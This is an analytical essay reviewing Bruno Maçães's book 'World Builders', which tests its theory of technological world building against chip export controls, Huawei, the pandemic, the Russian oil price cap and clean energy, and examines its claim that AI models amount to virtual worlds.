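# Bruno Maçães's "World Builders: Technology and the New Geopolitics" and what it says about AI

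## The book and its idea of world building

*World Builders: Technology and the New Geopolitics* is a book by the Portuguese political scientist Bruno Maçães about how great powers compete. Maçães argues that their main struggle is now to build the technological systems that everyone else will have to live in, rather than to win territory in a world they all share. These systems are telecommunications networks, chip supply chains, payment systems and, in time, virtual worlds that run on artificial intelligence. Cambridge University Press published it on 13 February 2025, and its account of events runs to the middle of 2024.

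Maçães took a doctorate in political science at Harvard and served from 2013 to 2015 as Portugal's secretary of state for European affairs, during the eurozone's debt crisis. He has since been an adviser at the consultancy Flint Global and a columnist for the New Statesman. The book's prologue and introduction set out its theory. Four chapters titled by year apply the theory to microchips and the Chinese telecoms company Huawei ("2018"), the pandemic ("2020"), the war in Ukraine ("2022") and clean energy ("2024"). The concluding chapter, *Masters of the Metaverse*, is about AI and the metaverse, a persistent virtual world that large numbers of people share at once.

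### Where the idea came from

Maçães had been moving towards this theory for some years. On City Journal's podcast he described his earlier books as a widening series. *The Dawn of Eurasia* was about the system of states, *History Has Begun* was about how the United States, the leading state, was changing from within, and *Geopolitics for the End Time*, written during the pandemic, was about the natural environment outside all states. Covid persuaded him that people would not be safe from nature until they lived in a wholly artificial world. Somebody would have to build that world, and the builder is unlikely to be neutral.

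He developed that thought in April 2022 in *A War of World Building*, an essay for City Journal. It starts from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who observed that for the ancient Greeks, human power could change nature only superficially. Maçães adds that while nature lay beyond anyone's reach, it could serve as an arbiter between rival powers. In a world that people have made, he argues, whoever built it has set the rules in advance, and the losers have no outside authority to appeal to. Three months later, in *The New Geopolitics*, an essay for Project Syndicate, he restated the idea in terms of operating systems and administrators, which the book uses throughout.

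Maçães writes that a disputed news story also helped prompt the book. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that subcontractors in China had hidden a chip little bigger than a grain of rice on motherboards from the American company Supermicro, giving attackers access to the networks of companies and government agencies. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon called for a retraction, but Bloomberg stood by its reporting. The dispute does little harm to the theory, because Maçães was struck by the kind of power the story described. Power over how a system works is worth more than any single thing inside it.

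### Players, programmers and a green sun

For Maçães, a state builds a world when it creates the technological conditions under which other states must act and keeps the ability to change the rules, or the state of play, when it wants to. Keeping that ability matters as much as creating the conditions, because a state that laid the world's cables and then lost all say over them would benefit everyone else but gain no power.

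Maçães's main metaphor for world building is the world game, in which most states are players and a few are programmers. As he put it in City Journal, "Your opponent is playing a video game. You are coding it." A state is a programmer if it has root access, the computing term for the power to change anything on a machine. According to the book, a state with root access could change any rule, make an exception to any rule, alter the current state of the game or, at the extreme, wipe the operating system and install another.

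The freezing of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022 illustrates both the power of controlling the payment system and the limits of that power. In a talk quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from Bruno Maçães*, Maçães said the money was "just an entry in a computer" in Frankfurt or New York, and Western governments could block it without military force. But the bank runs and capital flight they hoped for did not follow because, as Maçães explains, the world still wanted Russian oil and gas.

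Maçães's definition of a superpower varies. In the City Journal essay it is any state engaged in the battle to shape the rules, so there can be several. In the book it is the root account, which can do anything, and by that standard there is at most one and quite possibly none. Trevor Shelley's review of *World Builders* in the University Bookman also found it unclear whether the programmers are individuals or states. That criticism seems fair. Washington and Beijing do most of the building in the chapter on chips, but *Masters of the Metaverse* uses an entrepreneur, Elon Musk, to illustrate the idea of controlling a world because you built it.

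The other picture comes from J. R. R. Tolkien, whose distinction between magic and enchantment Maçães takes up in the book's introduction. Magic changes the primary world, the one everybody is already in. Tolkien counted machine technology as magic and called what it does "bulldozing", the levelling of mountains and filling of valleys. Enchantment makes a secondary world with its own laws, and people inside it believe what they find there because everything accords with those laws. Tolkien observed that anyone can imagine a green sun, but it takes a special craft to make a world in which one is believable. An army that seizes a province is changing the primary world, but in Maçães's account the superpowers are trying to make a secondary one and move everybody else into it.

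Maçães thinks a built world works best when its inhabitants take it for nature. The video game comparison lacks this idea, since players know that somebody wrote the game. The idea describes well how many people think about interest rates or the design of the internet, but it is weaker as an account of relations between great powers. Vladimir Putin, by Maçães's own account, went to war in Ukraine believing that the rules were Western rules. Xi Jinping warned in 2016 that a country whose core internet technology is in foreign hands has built its house on a shaky foundation. Neither man took the system for nature. It constrained them because their countries depended on it, and a state can depend on a system without believing in it.

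### Four neighbouring ideas

The struggle for land and sea lanes is the oldest idea related to world building. In 1511 Portugal captured Malacca, a natural chokepoint, and used it to divert the spice trade from the Red Sea to the route round the Cape. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American theorist of sea power, wrote at length about such chokepoints, but Maçães is more interested in a passage where Mahan discusses the Panama Canal before it existed.

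Mahan reasoned from distance. Before the canal, ships from New York and Liverpool had about equally far to go to reach the west coast of North America. With a canal, the line of equal distance would move across the Pacific until it ran through Shanghai and Melbourne, even if British ships took the Suez route. Every port on the near side of that line would be closer to New York than to Liverpool. The Caribbean, until then a dead end for trade, would become "one of the great highways of the world". So the United States could overtake Britain in a whole ocean's trade just by making sure that the canal was dug and that nobody else controlled it, without beating the Royal Navy or taking a British port. Maçães says this illustrates his central thesis that one reason to build a new world is that the builder will be well placed to rule it.

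The canal is a good example, but its later history makes it a more complicated one. To build and run it, the United States first gained control of a ten-mile-wide strip of Panamanian land, which is territory in the old-fashioned sense. Building the canal gave the United States a long head start, but it took soldiers and a treaty to turn that advantage into control. Under a later treaty, it handed the canal over in 1999 to Panama, a small state that had not built it. The trade routes the canal had created stayed in place.

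Industrial policy, meaning a government's support for chosen industries at home, is closer to world building than Maçães allows. He argues that industrial policy helps particular firms or sectors, whereas world building works on the background conditions of economic life, the most general of which are global. But governments have always counted schools, ports and power grids as industrial policy, and these are background conditions. Maçães also describes the new competition, in the chapter "2018", as the emergence of a global industrial policy. The workable difference is that a world builder sets conditions for other economies as well as its own.

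Maçães contrasts the present rivalry more sharply with the Cold War. Washington and Moscow each led a bloc with clear borders, and the two blocs traded little with each other. Maçães argues that both sides expected one system to prevail eventually. The United States and China share one economy. In the first three months of 2024, the United States sold China about $40 billion of goods and bought about $110 billion. Each country is trying to shape a system that both use, and Maçães sees decoupling, the deliberate cutting of ties with a rival, as a fight over the few technologies that give control of the rest.

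The fourth neighbouring idea is "weaponised interdependence", a term from political science. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, start from the finding that in many networks a few hubs come to have far more connections than the rest. Several of the most important economic networks centre on the United States, and a state with authority over a hub can spy on the traffic or cut somebody off. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor exploits its place in a network to gain "a bargaining advantage over others". On this account, states make weapons of networks that already exist.

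Maçães rejects that order of events. He objects to two authors he doesn't name, almost certainly Farrell and Newman, since he quotes a phrase about "asymmetric networks". He replies that states design such patterns as tools of statecraft, and that they don't arise naturally between nations. His main evidence is that Washington changed the rules of trade around 2019 to shut out Huawei. But this seems to support the view he rejects. Chipmakers around the world had come to rely on American tools, mostly for commercial reasons, and American officials then found that this gave them power over Huawei and used it. Maçães is more convincing about the future. Governments now investing in networks or chips have seen how a hub can be used against a rival, so they may well design the next networks as tools of statecraft from the start.

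### Two crews on one ship

If rivals could each build a world and live in it, there would be much less to fight about. Maçães denies that they can. In City Journal he imagined two programmers struggling over one monitor, where a mountain scene keeps flattening into a plain and rising again until one of them gives up. In the book the image is a ship whose crew has split into two groups. They cannot divide the vessel into spheres of influence, so they must fight for control of all of it. Set out step by step, the argument runs like this:

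1. Two powers can keep to separate spheres only if there is neutral space in which to draw a line between them, as there was in the Cold War.
2. No such space remains, because states now act inside a fully developed technological system.
3. A state that does not create its own environment will live in one that another state has created.
4. A technological system, like a ship, works only as a whole.
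5. Therefore the United States and China are competing for the whole.

Maçães's claim about neutral space is hard to reconcile with his point that nuclear weapons had already joined the two sides of the Cold War in a single technological system. He is right about the weapons, but the two spheres still lasted for forty years. The line between them ran through the middle of Berlin, which was hardly neutral ground, and armies and the fear of escalation kept it in place. So a shared technological system can exist alongside a division into spheres.

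Maçães also exaggerates when he claims that nature no longer plays a part. In *Empires of the Future* (2025), a review for Law & Liberty, Graham McAleer uses Mahan to argue against him. Steam freed ships from the wind, but steamers needed coal, which made Hawaii worth having, and every later strategy has also needed firm land and people to guard it. The book itself contains a counterexample in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips and which a navy could blockade. The more modest claim that technology now fills much of the space between states still holds. That is enough to make states nervous, but it does not show that no line can be drawn.

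The argument is strongest, at least for small and middling states, when it says that somebody else will build whatever you do not. Few of these states could make their own mobile network equipment. But the builder need not be a state, or any single party. After the Huawei affair, American officials promoted open standards that let a carrier mix equipment from different makers. Maçães would answer that this was a geopolitical move too, and he has a point, because the head of the American telecoms regulator said openly that it would push the market towards software, where American firms are strongest. An open standard can still favour one country's firms, but it is much harder for its author to switch off, and the power to switch things off is half of what the book means by world building.

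The ship metaphor also fits many technical systems poorly, because a ship has only one hull and one rudder. The United States, Russia, the European Union and China each run a satellite navigation system, and an ordinary phone can use several of them together. Rival mobile phone standards operated side by side for years, and calls passed between them without trouble. China's Great Firewall, which blocks selected foreign websites and platforms, has left room for separate Chinese platforms on an internet that still connects to the rest of the world's. Maçães discusses the firewall as a case of decoupling but doesn't consider what it means for his metaphor. He also argues, against American chip policy, that technology can develop along many paths and that blocking them all may be impossible. If that is true, a rival can build a separate system, which the image of a single ship doesn't allow for.

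The metaphor does fit some layers of the system. A reserve currency is valuable because everybody else uses it, and Maçães is right that Russia could not create a replacement for the dollar by decree. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from a single Dutch company. In these cases a duplicate is slow and extremely expensive to build, and whoever holds the original has leverage in the meantime. But that leverage depends on the cost of a duplicate, which can change, and each use of the leverage gives those it hurts more reason to pay that cost.

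Even if the system were indivisible, it would not follow that each side must try to take all of it. If fighting over the system could destroy it, both sides would have a good reason to share control. Maçães argues that no rule can bind the power that makes the rules, so nothing secures an agreement between programmers. Yet Washington and Moscow signed arms control treaties with no authority above them, and largely kept them while each could see that the other was doing the same. A state can also want to avoid living in somebody else's world without wanting anybody to live in its own. By Maçães's account, the Chinese authorities put up the Great Firewall to keep control over information and internet technology at home, which does not require anyone outside China to live behind it.

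## The book's evidence from chips, the pandemic, war and energy, and reviewers' objections

In the four chapters named after years, Maçães tries to show that governments already behave as world builders. He begins with his weakest evidence, the Bloomberg report about Supermicro's motherboards. According to Bloomberg, the hidden chips could contact anonymous computers on the internet, fetch new code and change how a server worked. An intruder with that degree of control, which hackers call "god mode", could get past passwords, steal encryption keys and block security updates. Maçães mentions in one sentence that Supermicro, Apple and Amazon wanted the story retracted, but otherwise tells it more or less as fact. Even if the story prompted the book, that doesn't make it evidence for the book's argument. He doesn't need it, because the dispute over Huawei happened in public and supports the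 same point better.

### Huawei and the exception to the rules

Huawei sells the equipment that mobile phone networks run on. By 2019 it held more of the patents essential to 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, than any other company, and a Dutch carrier put its price advantage at 60 per cent. Engineers expected 5G to connect factories, power plants, ports and vehicles as well as phones. Maçães says these become "peripherals", which send data to the network and take commands from it. American officials feared that whoever supplied the network could spy on everything connected to it or shut it all down. The book has no case of Huawei doing either, but the possibility was enough for American officials to act.

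The United States responded in stages. In 2019 the government put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that American firms may not supply without a licence. Many firms reportedly kept selling to Huawei through foreign subsidiaries. A rule of May 2020 therefore required any company, American or not, to get a licence if its product for Huawei depended on American tools. In August the Trump administration extended the restrictions to chipmakers anywhere in the world that used American software or equipment. Meanwhile, the American ambassador in Berlin warned that Germany would get less intelligence from Washington if it kept Huawei in its networks.

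Maçães infers that the rules of world trade had always been programmable, and that Washington had simply written an exception for Huawei. His best evidence is Britain's decision. The National Cyber Security Centre advised that British operators could no longer rely on Huawei, because the next American measure might cut off its supplies at short notice. Maçães exaggerates when he says that the British authorities had nothing against the firm, since the government had classed it as a high-risk vendor in January 2020. But at that point Britain still meant to let Huawei supply part of its 5G network. Washington then made it imprudent to buy from Huawei, whatever the buyer thought about spying. Maçães's inference holds here because Washington shaped the conditions under which other states had to choose.

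### The October 2022 controls and the claim of root access

The most advanced chips depend on a machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes. It fires a laser twice at droplets of molten tin, turning them into plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors guide that light onto a silicon wafer to draw the transistors. In a New Statesman article, *The future world order will be decided by the war over semiconductors*, Maçães (2022) described a machine the size of a city bus, with 100,000 parts and a price of $150 million. He argued that the fight over chips would decide the future world order because it determines which weapons each side can bring to a war. He wrote this in August 2022, two months before Washington's biggest move against China's chip industry, so he deserves some credit for focusing on chips.

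American officials had already kept one of these machines out of China. The Dutch government licensed the sale in 2018, the White House raised it with the visiting Dutch prime minister in July 2019, and the Dutch then let the licence lapse. Yet by the summer of 2022 SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, had produced a 7-nanometre chip without one, two years after reaching 14 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean more advanced generations of chips. Maçães thinks the restrictions helped SMIC, because Chinese technology companies that couldn't buy abroad might become its best customers.

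On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to the whole chain of chip production. The new controls covered advanced computing chips, the equipment for making chips, and whatever China would need to develop that equipment itself. They also covered design software, which is needed to lay out a chip with a hundred billion features. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, called the approach "small yard, high fence", meaning tight protection for a few technologies and open trade in the rest. The controls did not cover the older kinds of chip used in washing machines.

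Maçães sees this as an exercise of root access. He argues that chips are like the lowest layer of a computer's operating system. The rest of the technological system runs on top of them, so whoever controls chip production can rewrite everything above. He thinks Washington tries to stifle Chinese industry while continuing to sell to it because Washington is like a programmer, whose power depends on the program continuing to run.

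Money is a plainer explanation. Many American equipment makers earned around a third of their revenue in China. The book itself cites a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of American firms whose Chinese customers fell under the controls. The study estimated that these firms lost an average of $857 million in market value and $130 billion in total, which implies about 150 suppliers. These figures reflect what investors feared, and actual lost sales could be larger or smaller. Still, the losses are hard to reconcile with the metaphor, since the root user of a computer loses no money by typing a command.

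A root user doesn't need anyone's consent, but Washington had to persuade the Dutch to give theirs. In Maçães's account of chips, ASML has the closest thing to literal root access. It emerged in May 2024 that the company had assured the Dutch government it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The United States can put pressure on ASML but can't disable the machines itself.

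Maçães ends up quite critical of the controls. He doubts that Washington can block every path to advanced chips, and he thinks that squeezing China out of markets and supply chains would almost certainly have worked better than the measures of October 2022. He also describes a counter-strategy from Lu Feng, a Chinese political economist, in which China would build a complete production line for older chips and use sales in its enormous home market to fund the learning. Foreign firms would lose their customers, and Chinese firms would have time to work their way up to advanced chips. If this could work, the United States has a strong bargaining position that weakens over time. The chip case does show a great power trying to set the conditions under which a rival must develop, but it doesn't show that anyone has root access.

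Washington has since loosened its export controls on chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. That same month Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had yet to produce a working chip. As of late 2026 the best Chinese AI models trail the strongest American ones by some months. American officials also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they are right, Chinese firms are drawing on American models in a way that chip controls do little to prevent. Maçães had predicted something like this when he wrote that the more Washington used its power, the harder China would try to hack the system.

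### Lockdown as a redesign of the economy

In *Chapter Two*, Maçães (2025) discusses the pandemic, when governments closed workplaces and pushed much of office work, schooling and shopping online within weeks. He reasons that if governments could recreate economic life to stop a virus, they could presumably recreate it for other goals that people want just as much. According to getAbstract, a service that summarises books and articles, he had already compared the economy to a computer program that coders can keep editing in a Foreign Policy article about the 2020 recession.

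McAleer replies that compliance with lockdowns was always patchy, that exemptions were widespread and that resistance grew with time. He also gives the good example of American liberal arts colleges. Before Covid, the conventional wisdom was that they would survive only by moving teaching online. Students turned out to dislike online teaching, and according to McAleer the colleges that let students stay on campus did best.

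I would add to Maçães's list that most of the pandemic measures ended quickly. China kept the strictest controls of any large country and dropped them in December 2022, shortly after protests in its cities. Working from home did last, but largely because employees liked it, and hardly at all because governments required it. So the pandemic is good evidence that a frightened public will let the state shut down a large part of the economy for a while. Redesigning the economy and making the changes last is much harder, and Maçães gets from one to the other with only the word "presumably".

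The pandemic also provides little evidence about geopolitics, because lockdowns restricted a government's own population, while the theory is about setting conditions for other countries. Maçães connects the two by arguing that the most general background conditions are global. That may well be right, but the lockdowns are not evidence for it.

### The oil price cap and the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a harder test of the book's argument. In *Chapter Three*, Maçães (2025) observes that rising powers have almost always displaced leading ones through a great war, which nuclear weapons have made suicidal. He thinks a power can instead shape the environment so that its opponent loses before any direct clash. In his view, the United States beat the Soviet Union partly this way, with precision weapons and electronics that Moscow couldn't match. He thinks the United States has again "moved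 the game one level up" against Russia.

Maçães's main example is the cap on the price of Russian oil, which he calls "a remarkably creative solution". Western governments wanted to cut Russia's income, but forcing its oil off the market would have raised prices sharply and hurt their own economies. So from December 2022 they let Western companies ship, insure or finance Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. Because those companies dominated the business, Russia would in theory keep exporting oil but earn less from it. On the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, the economist Catherine Wolfram called the cap "a brand-new policy tool" and said that the standard expectation that a producer facing a price cap will want to produce less didn't really apply.

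Russia's income did fall at first. In February 2023 the state's receipts from oil sales were 45 per cent of what they had been a year earlier. But the European Union had stopped buying most Russian crude on the day the cap began, and Russia had to send oil all the way from the Baltic to India and accept lower prices. Maçães acknowledges that these shifts would have moved prices without any cap, so we can't tell from the early figures how much the cap achieved.

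Russia then got round it by using older tankers with obscure owners, some of which switch off their transponders to hide their movements. The share of tankers leaving Russian ports with unknown insurers rose from 19 per cent in the month before the invasion to 45 per cent by March 2023. By August, three-quarters of Russia's seaborne crude travelled without Western insurance. In September, traders told Reuters that Indian buyers were paying nearly $80 a barrel.

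All these numbers are in the book. McAleer thinks Maçães should treat them as a significant concession, because he predicts a great increase in sovereign power, yet grey-market traders who obey no state got around the cap. I think this is half right. The shadow fleet served one state, Russia, and much of the oil it carried went to another, India. Washington could have threatened the buyers with sanctions, as two senators proposed in September 2022. Maçães argues that it held back because it was courting India as a partner against China. So traders could evade the cap in large part because other states had choices and the United States wanted things from them. States still look powerful in this episode, but the United States, the programmer in Maçães's metaphor, looks a lot like another player.

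Russia's response to financial sanctions followed a similar course. The share of Russian exports paid for in yuan rose from 0.4 per cent before the war to 14 per cent by September 2022. Maçães grants that Washington's financial power weakens the more Washington uses it. He also writes that nobody can both make the rules and act like one of the players. This is a serious admission, because in his own theory the programmers are all players too.

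The battlefield evidence is mixed. The Pentagon secretly altered the Himars rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they couldn't fire into Russia, which is close to literal root access to a weapon in someone else's hands. But by late 2023 Russian jamming was making the rockets miss. McAleer adds a Daily Telegraph report that Russia had collected more American Javelin missiles from the battlefield than the Ukrainians had, despite the 200 or so chips in each one. This objection is weaker than it looks, since captured missiles run out and Russia can't readily make more.

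His point about uranium is better. American reactors depended on a supply chain that Washington had not built and could not quickly replace. The United States paid Russia about $800 million for uranium in 2023, while trying to wreck the Russian economy. In May 2024 the Department of Energy acknowledged that moving away from Russian fuel would take time. Congress banned the imports that month but allowed waivers until 2028.

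Perhaps the most damaging concession Maçães makes is that fully artificial worlds are fragile, and at least as easy to break as to build. In his view, Russia wants to refuse the rules and strain the system until it breaks. But if breaking is easier than building, a state that cannot build a rival system still has power over one that can. The world game, with its few programmers and many helpless players, does not account for this power. Maçães adds that a military lead based on technology always disappears once rivals learn the same technology. He leaves the outcome in Ukraine open.

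### Clean energy as unlimited energy

The last case, clean energy, is the most speculative. Sunlight and wind are free, so once a solar farm is built, each further unit of electricity costs almost nothing, which economists call zero marginal cost. Maçães (2025), in *Chapter Four*, compares this to information, where the first copy is expensive and the rest cost next to nothing. He suggests that clean energy "may turn out to be unlimited or unconstrained" by the standards of fossil fuels, because it uses up no finite stock and does less damage to the planet. He also argues that whoever designs the new energy system will run it.

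Electricity can't be copied like a computer file, and doubling a solar farm's output means buying twice as many panels. Even a paper for Earth4All, a group that campaigns for this kind of energy transition, estimates that the cheapest mix of solar, wind and batteries would need three to five times as much solar and wind capacity as existing demand. Once all of that had been paid for, power would be nearly free for most of the year. Giacomo Bruni (2025), reviewing *World Builders* for the Journal of Peace Research's book notes, objects that Maçães makes claims about limitless energy "without sufficient empirical support". Maçães does hedge with "may", but I think Bruni is right, because the supply of electricity can be limited even if the next kilowatt-hour costs nothing to produce.

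It is also unclear how much power the builder would keep. China dominates the manufacture of solar panels and batteries, and Maçães reads the American tariffs of May 2024, which raised the duty on Chinese electric cars from 25 to 100 per cent, as a sign that the United States had lost the first round. But a country that exports solar panels can only refuse to sell more, and those already installed keep working, whereas a country that exports gas can close the pipeline. Maçães could answer that software increasingly ties wind farms, solar parks and batteries into a single "virtual power plant", and that whoever controls the software could turn it off. That is a fair point, but the power would then come from the software, and would exist even if the energy were expensive.

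Cheap energy matters to Maçães because he expects it to run the metaverse, where he thinks much of human life will move. Bruni finds as little evidence for this "virtual migration" as for the limitless energy. In a single sentence, the reviewer for India's World asks whether the metaverse is just the latest example of what the political scientist James C. Scott called "seeing like a state". Scott argued that governments simplify a society on paper so that they can manage it, and that their grand schemes fail because they leave out what people on the ground know and do. This criticism fits the price cap at least as well. Western officials designed the cap around the insurers and shipowners they could see, and the trade moved to others outside their view.

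### Reviews and endorsements

None of these reviewers dismisses the book. Bruni admires its breadth and originality. The India's World review is mostly favourable, though the reviewer finds that so many themes can sidetrack a reader. McAleer calls it sophisticated thinking that time may prove right. His doubts are philosophical. He follows Aristotle and Aquinas in seeing human beings as animals who belong to the Earth, so he doesn't believe they can leave nature behind. The Wikipedia article *Bruno Maçães* also lists a review by the international relations scholar G. John Ikenberry in Foreign Affairs and a piece by John Thornhill in the Financial Times.

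Cambridge University Press's page for the book gives a more favorable impression. It prints thirteen quotations under the heading "Reviews", but twelve are promotional endorsements. The political scientist Ivan Krastev calls it "a great book", and the economist Branko Milanovic calls it seminal. Another endorser is the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir. Maçães visited the company in 2023 and describes its battlefield software at length and with some awe. The thirteenth quotation is from Bruni's review, with the criticism cut and replaced by an ellipsis.

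## Why Maçães calls AI a virtual world rather than an agent

Maçães means almost literally that AI is a virtual world, whereas the chips, payment systems and power grids of the book's earlier chapters are virtual worlds only by comparison. In "Second Genesis", the second half of *Masters of the Metaverse*, he argues that AI is an artificial environment that runs on computers, follows its own rules and surrounds the people who use it. He writes that theorists who picture AI as an agent, an oracle, a genie or a tool "all miss the point". His argument begins with how a large language model writes a sentence.

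### How a language model writes

A large language model is an AI system that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Maçães takes his description of the process from Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, who define such a model as a conditional probability distribution, P(next word | words so far). For any stretch of text, the model gives a probability to every word that could follow. A program draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can also be parts of words or punctuation marks.)

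Suppose the prompt is "The ship sailed into the". To keep this invented example small, only three words can follow, and only two can follow each of those:

| First word | Probability | Second word | Probability after the first | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 0.6 | at | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| harbour | 0.6 | under | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| storm | 0.3 | and | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| storm | 0.3 | singing | 0.2 | 0.06 |
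| sky | 0.1 | above | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| sky | 0.1 | like | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The last column is the product of the two probabilities. With three possible words at every step, ten steps would give 59,049 continuations, and a real model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. Maçães quotes Shanahan and colleagues, who compare this branching tree to a "multiverse" in which each branch is a distinct world. One run in ten puts the ship in the sky, and after that the most likely words are those that suit a flying ship. This is close to Tolkien's requirement that a green sun be believable in its own world.

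Maçães concludes that a model has no content, only "a set of rules for generating content". A search engine finds existing pages, while a prompt produces new text that follows the patterns of the old, such as a Shakespearean sonnet about Taylor Swift. Maçães calls the result a virtual internet, one of endless possible variations on the existing one. People who search the web have to resolve contradictions between the results, but they can ask a model for the result they want.

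Maçães is right about the difference between searching and generating, but he exaggerates when he calls the model empty. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model that names France as World Cup champions because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. That answer would hardly change if the model generated it many times, whereas a made-up answer would vary. So a trained model does hold something very like facts, some of them out of date. By 2023 developers had also connected models to outside websites, so a prompt may now start a search.

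### Laws of nature for an artificial world

In Maçães's account, the model plays the role that the laws of nature play in the physical world. Physical laws determine what can follow from what without listing every event. The regularities a model has learned do something similar for text, which is why it can produce coherent scenes that nobody has ever described.

The game of twenty questions shows where the analogy fails. A person who thinks of an object sticks to it, but a language model, as Shanahan and colleagues explain, doesn't commit to one. Each answer only narrows the set of objects that would fit. If the player asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that is just as consistent with the earlier answers. In the physical world, whatever is in a closed box is there before anyone opens it. A system could get round this by writing the object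 down in a hidden note, but then the note would keep the fact fixed, rather than the model's learned regularities.

Researchers who want AI to learn directly from the physical world raise another objection. According to *Hello, World3*, they argue that language and video models cannot supply a causal law of that world, however well they capture its patterns. This objection is less serious for Maçães's view, because an artificial world needs only its own laws.

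### Does a metaverse need AI?

Maçães wants the metaverse to be more than a set of websites. "One accesses the internet. One enters the metaverse", he writes. It also has to continue after the visitor leaves. He calls a world autonomous if it doesn't disappear when people stop thinking about it.

Maçães argues that the order in an autonomous virtual world can come from neither the laws of nature nor human thought and will. The laws of nature would just produce physical reality, and a world ordered by human thought and will would depend on people's thinking, so it wouldn't be autonomous. He infers that some other intelligence must govern it, and that a genuine metaverse therefore cannot exist before powerful AI.

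The premise about human thought is the weak one because it confuses writing rules with carrying them out. A programmer has to think while writing a game, but the game can then run on a server all night, and its crops will grow with no players and nobody thinking about it. Maçães's own chapter describes worlds that ran without AI. Lucasfilm Games built Habitat, a shared virtual world for thousands of users, in 1985, and he considers X, formerly Twitter, a virtual world because it keeps developing while its users sleep. Other people's thinking does keep X going, as he could reply, but it doesn't keep the empty game server going.

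People who have tried to build virtual worlds don't define them by AI either. Philip Rosedale, the founder of Second Life, told the World Economic Forum that he had wondered whether linking many computers could make a world big and interesting enough for people to create things in. The novelist Neal Stephenson, who coined the word "metaverse" in *Snow Crash* (1992), describes it in Ball's *Interviewing Epic Games Founder/CEO Tim Sweeney and Author/Entrepreneur Neal Stephenson* as a place where people move around and meet, where many creators build things, and which no single entity controls. That last condition is a problem for Maçães, who expects whoever builds the metaverse to control it.

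A more modest premise would work better. Designers can write rules that run without them, but they can't write a response to everything a visitor might try. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) calls it "untenable" to script characters by hand for every possible interaction in an open world. So a virtual world may well need AI to be open-ended, though it doesn't need AI to persist.

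### A town of twenty-five characters

The same paper gives Maçães his main example. Park and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, put 25 characters in Smallville, a simulated town that resembles the video game *The Sims*. They wrote a paragraph about each character's work and relationships, and used a version of ChatGPT to generate what the characters did and said. Software kept a running diary of everything each character saw or did. Before an action, it retrieved the entries with the highest scores, where

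score = recency + importance + relevance

and each term ran from 0 to 1. The model itself had rated how important each memory was. Two or three times a day in game time, it also drew general conclusions from the diary. Finally, it planned each day in advance, without which a character called Klaus would have eaten lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one.

The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, and gave another a crush on Klaus. They then left the town alone for two game days. The share of characters who knew about the party rose from 4 per cent to 52 per cent. Isabella's invitation reached twelve others, and five came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they were busy, and four liked the idea but had never planned to go. The characters also made mistakes. Some walked into shops after closing time, and one described her neighbour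 Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, another sign that the model isn't empty of content. Simulating the two days took several real days and cost thousands of dollars.

Maçães's summary follows the paper's wording closely, and he is right that nobody scripted the spread of the news. But he doesn't mention that the researchers drew the town's map by hand and ran it on ordinary web-game software. A server recorded where everyone was and what state each object was in. The language model supplied the characters' behaviour and some of its effects, such as a coffee machine changing from "off" to "brewing coffee". Smallville persisted because people had programmed the server and the system that stored the characters' diaries. The experiment is better evidence that a model can control agents inside a world than that a model is itself a world, although Park and colleagues say in a footnote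 that their characters have no genuine agency.

A later game, *Unbounded* (2024), fits Maçães's claim better because a language model does most of what the Stanford team programmed by hand. One model sets up the surroundings, tells the story, tracks the main character's condition and generates that character's behaviour. A second model plays the part of the user.

### Generated worlds and the missing metaverse

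Maçães also relies on Sora, the video generator that OpenAI introduced in February 2024. Sora breaks video into small patches of space and time and handles them much as a language model handles words. Maçães thinks scaling up such systems is a promising way to build general-purpose generators of virtual worlds. He quotes the Chinese technology founder Li Zhifei, who thought language models emulate the world of thought and video models emulate the physical world. However, Sora's clips are closer to films than to worlds, because they play the same way whatever the viewer does.

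Later systems have removed that limitation. Campbell and Lai (2025), in *AI Learned to Talk. Now it's Learning to Build Reality*, an essay for the investment firm a16z, use the term "world model" for AI that generates virtual environments. One example is Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025. A user types a description, and can then explore the scene as if playing a video game and change it with further prompts. The technology company Plain Concepts explains that Genie 3 and a rival, Mirage 2, use no game engine. A neural network predicts every pixel from the user's inputs and what has happened so far.

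In these systems the model is the virtual world, and Maçães deserves credit for seeing by mid-2024 where video generation was going. But at launch Genie 3's worlds stayed coherent for only several minutes, and by his own definition they were not autonomous. A 1985 game that kept its records on a server came much closer to meeting that definition.

His last example is the digital twin, a computer model of a real thing that engineers can test in its place. A chipmaker can try out an idea for a few dollars of computing time instead of running a physical experiment that might cost millions. Maçães recalls that the mathematician Richard Hamming told Bell Labs management about seventy years ago that simulations would one day replace nine experiments in ten. But people wrote the rules for Hamming's simulations. And a twin is useful only if it matches the original, so it has to follow the physical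 world's laws rather than its own.

The metaverse has done much worse than AI models. Stephenson told The Irish Times (2023) that "the whole metaverse thing exploded" in late 2021, when Facebook renamed itself Meta and he saw an opening to help build the metaverse's foundations. In January 2026 Meta began laying off about a tenth of the staff in its division for headsets and virtual worlds, and said it was moving investment from the metaverse to wearable devices. People mostly use AI in chat windows, office software and programming tools, not in virtual worlds. AI can therefore spread widely without a metaverse, though this doesn't refute Maçães's claim that a metaverse needs AI.

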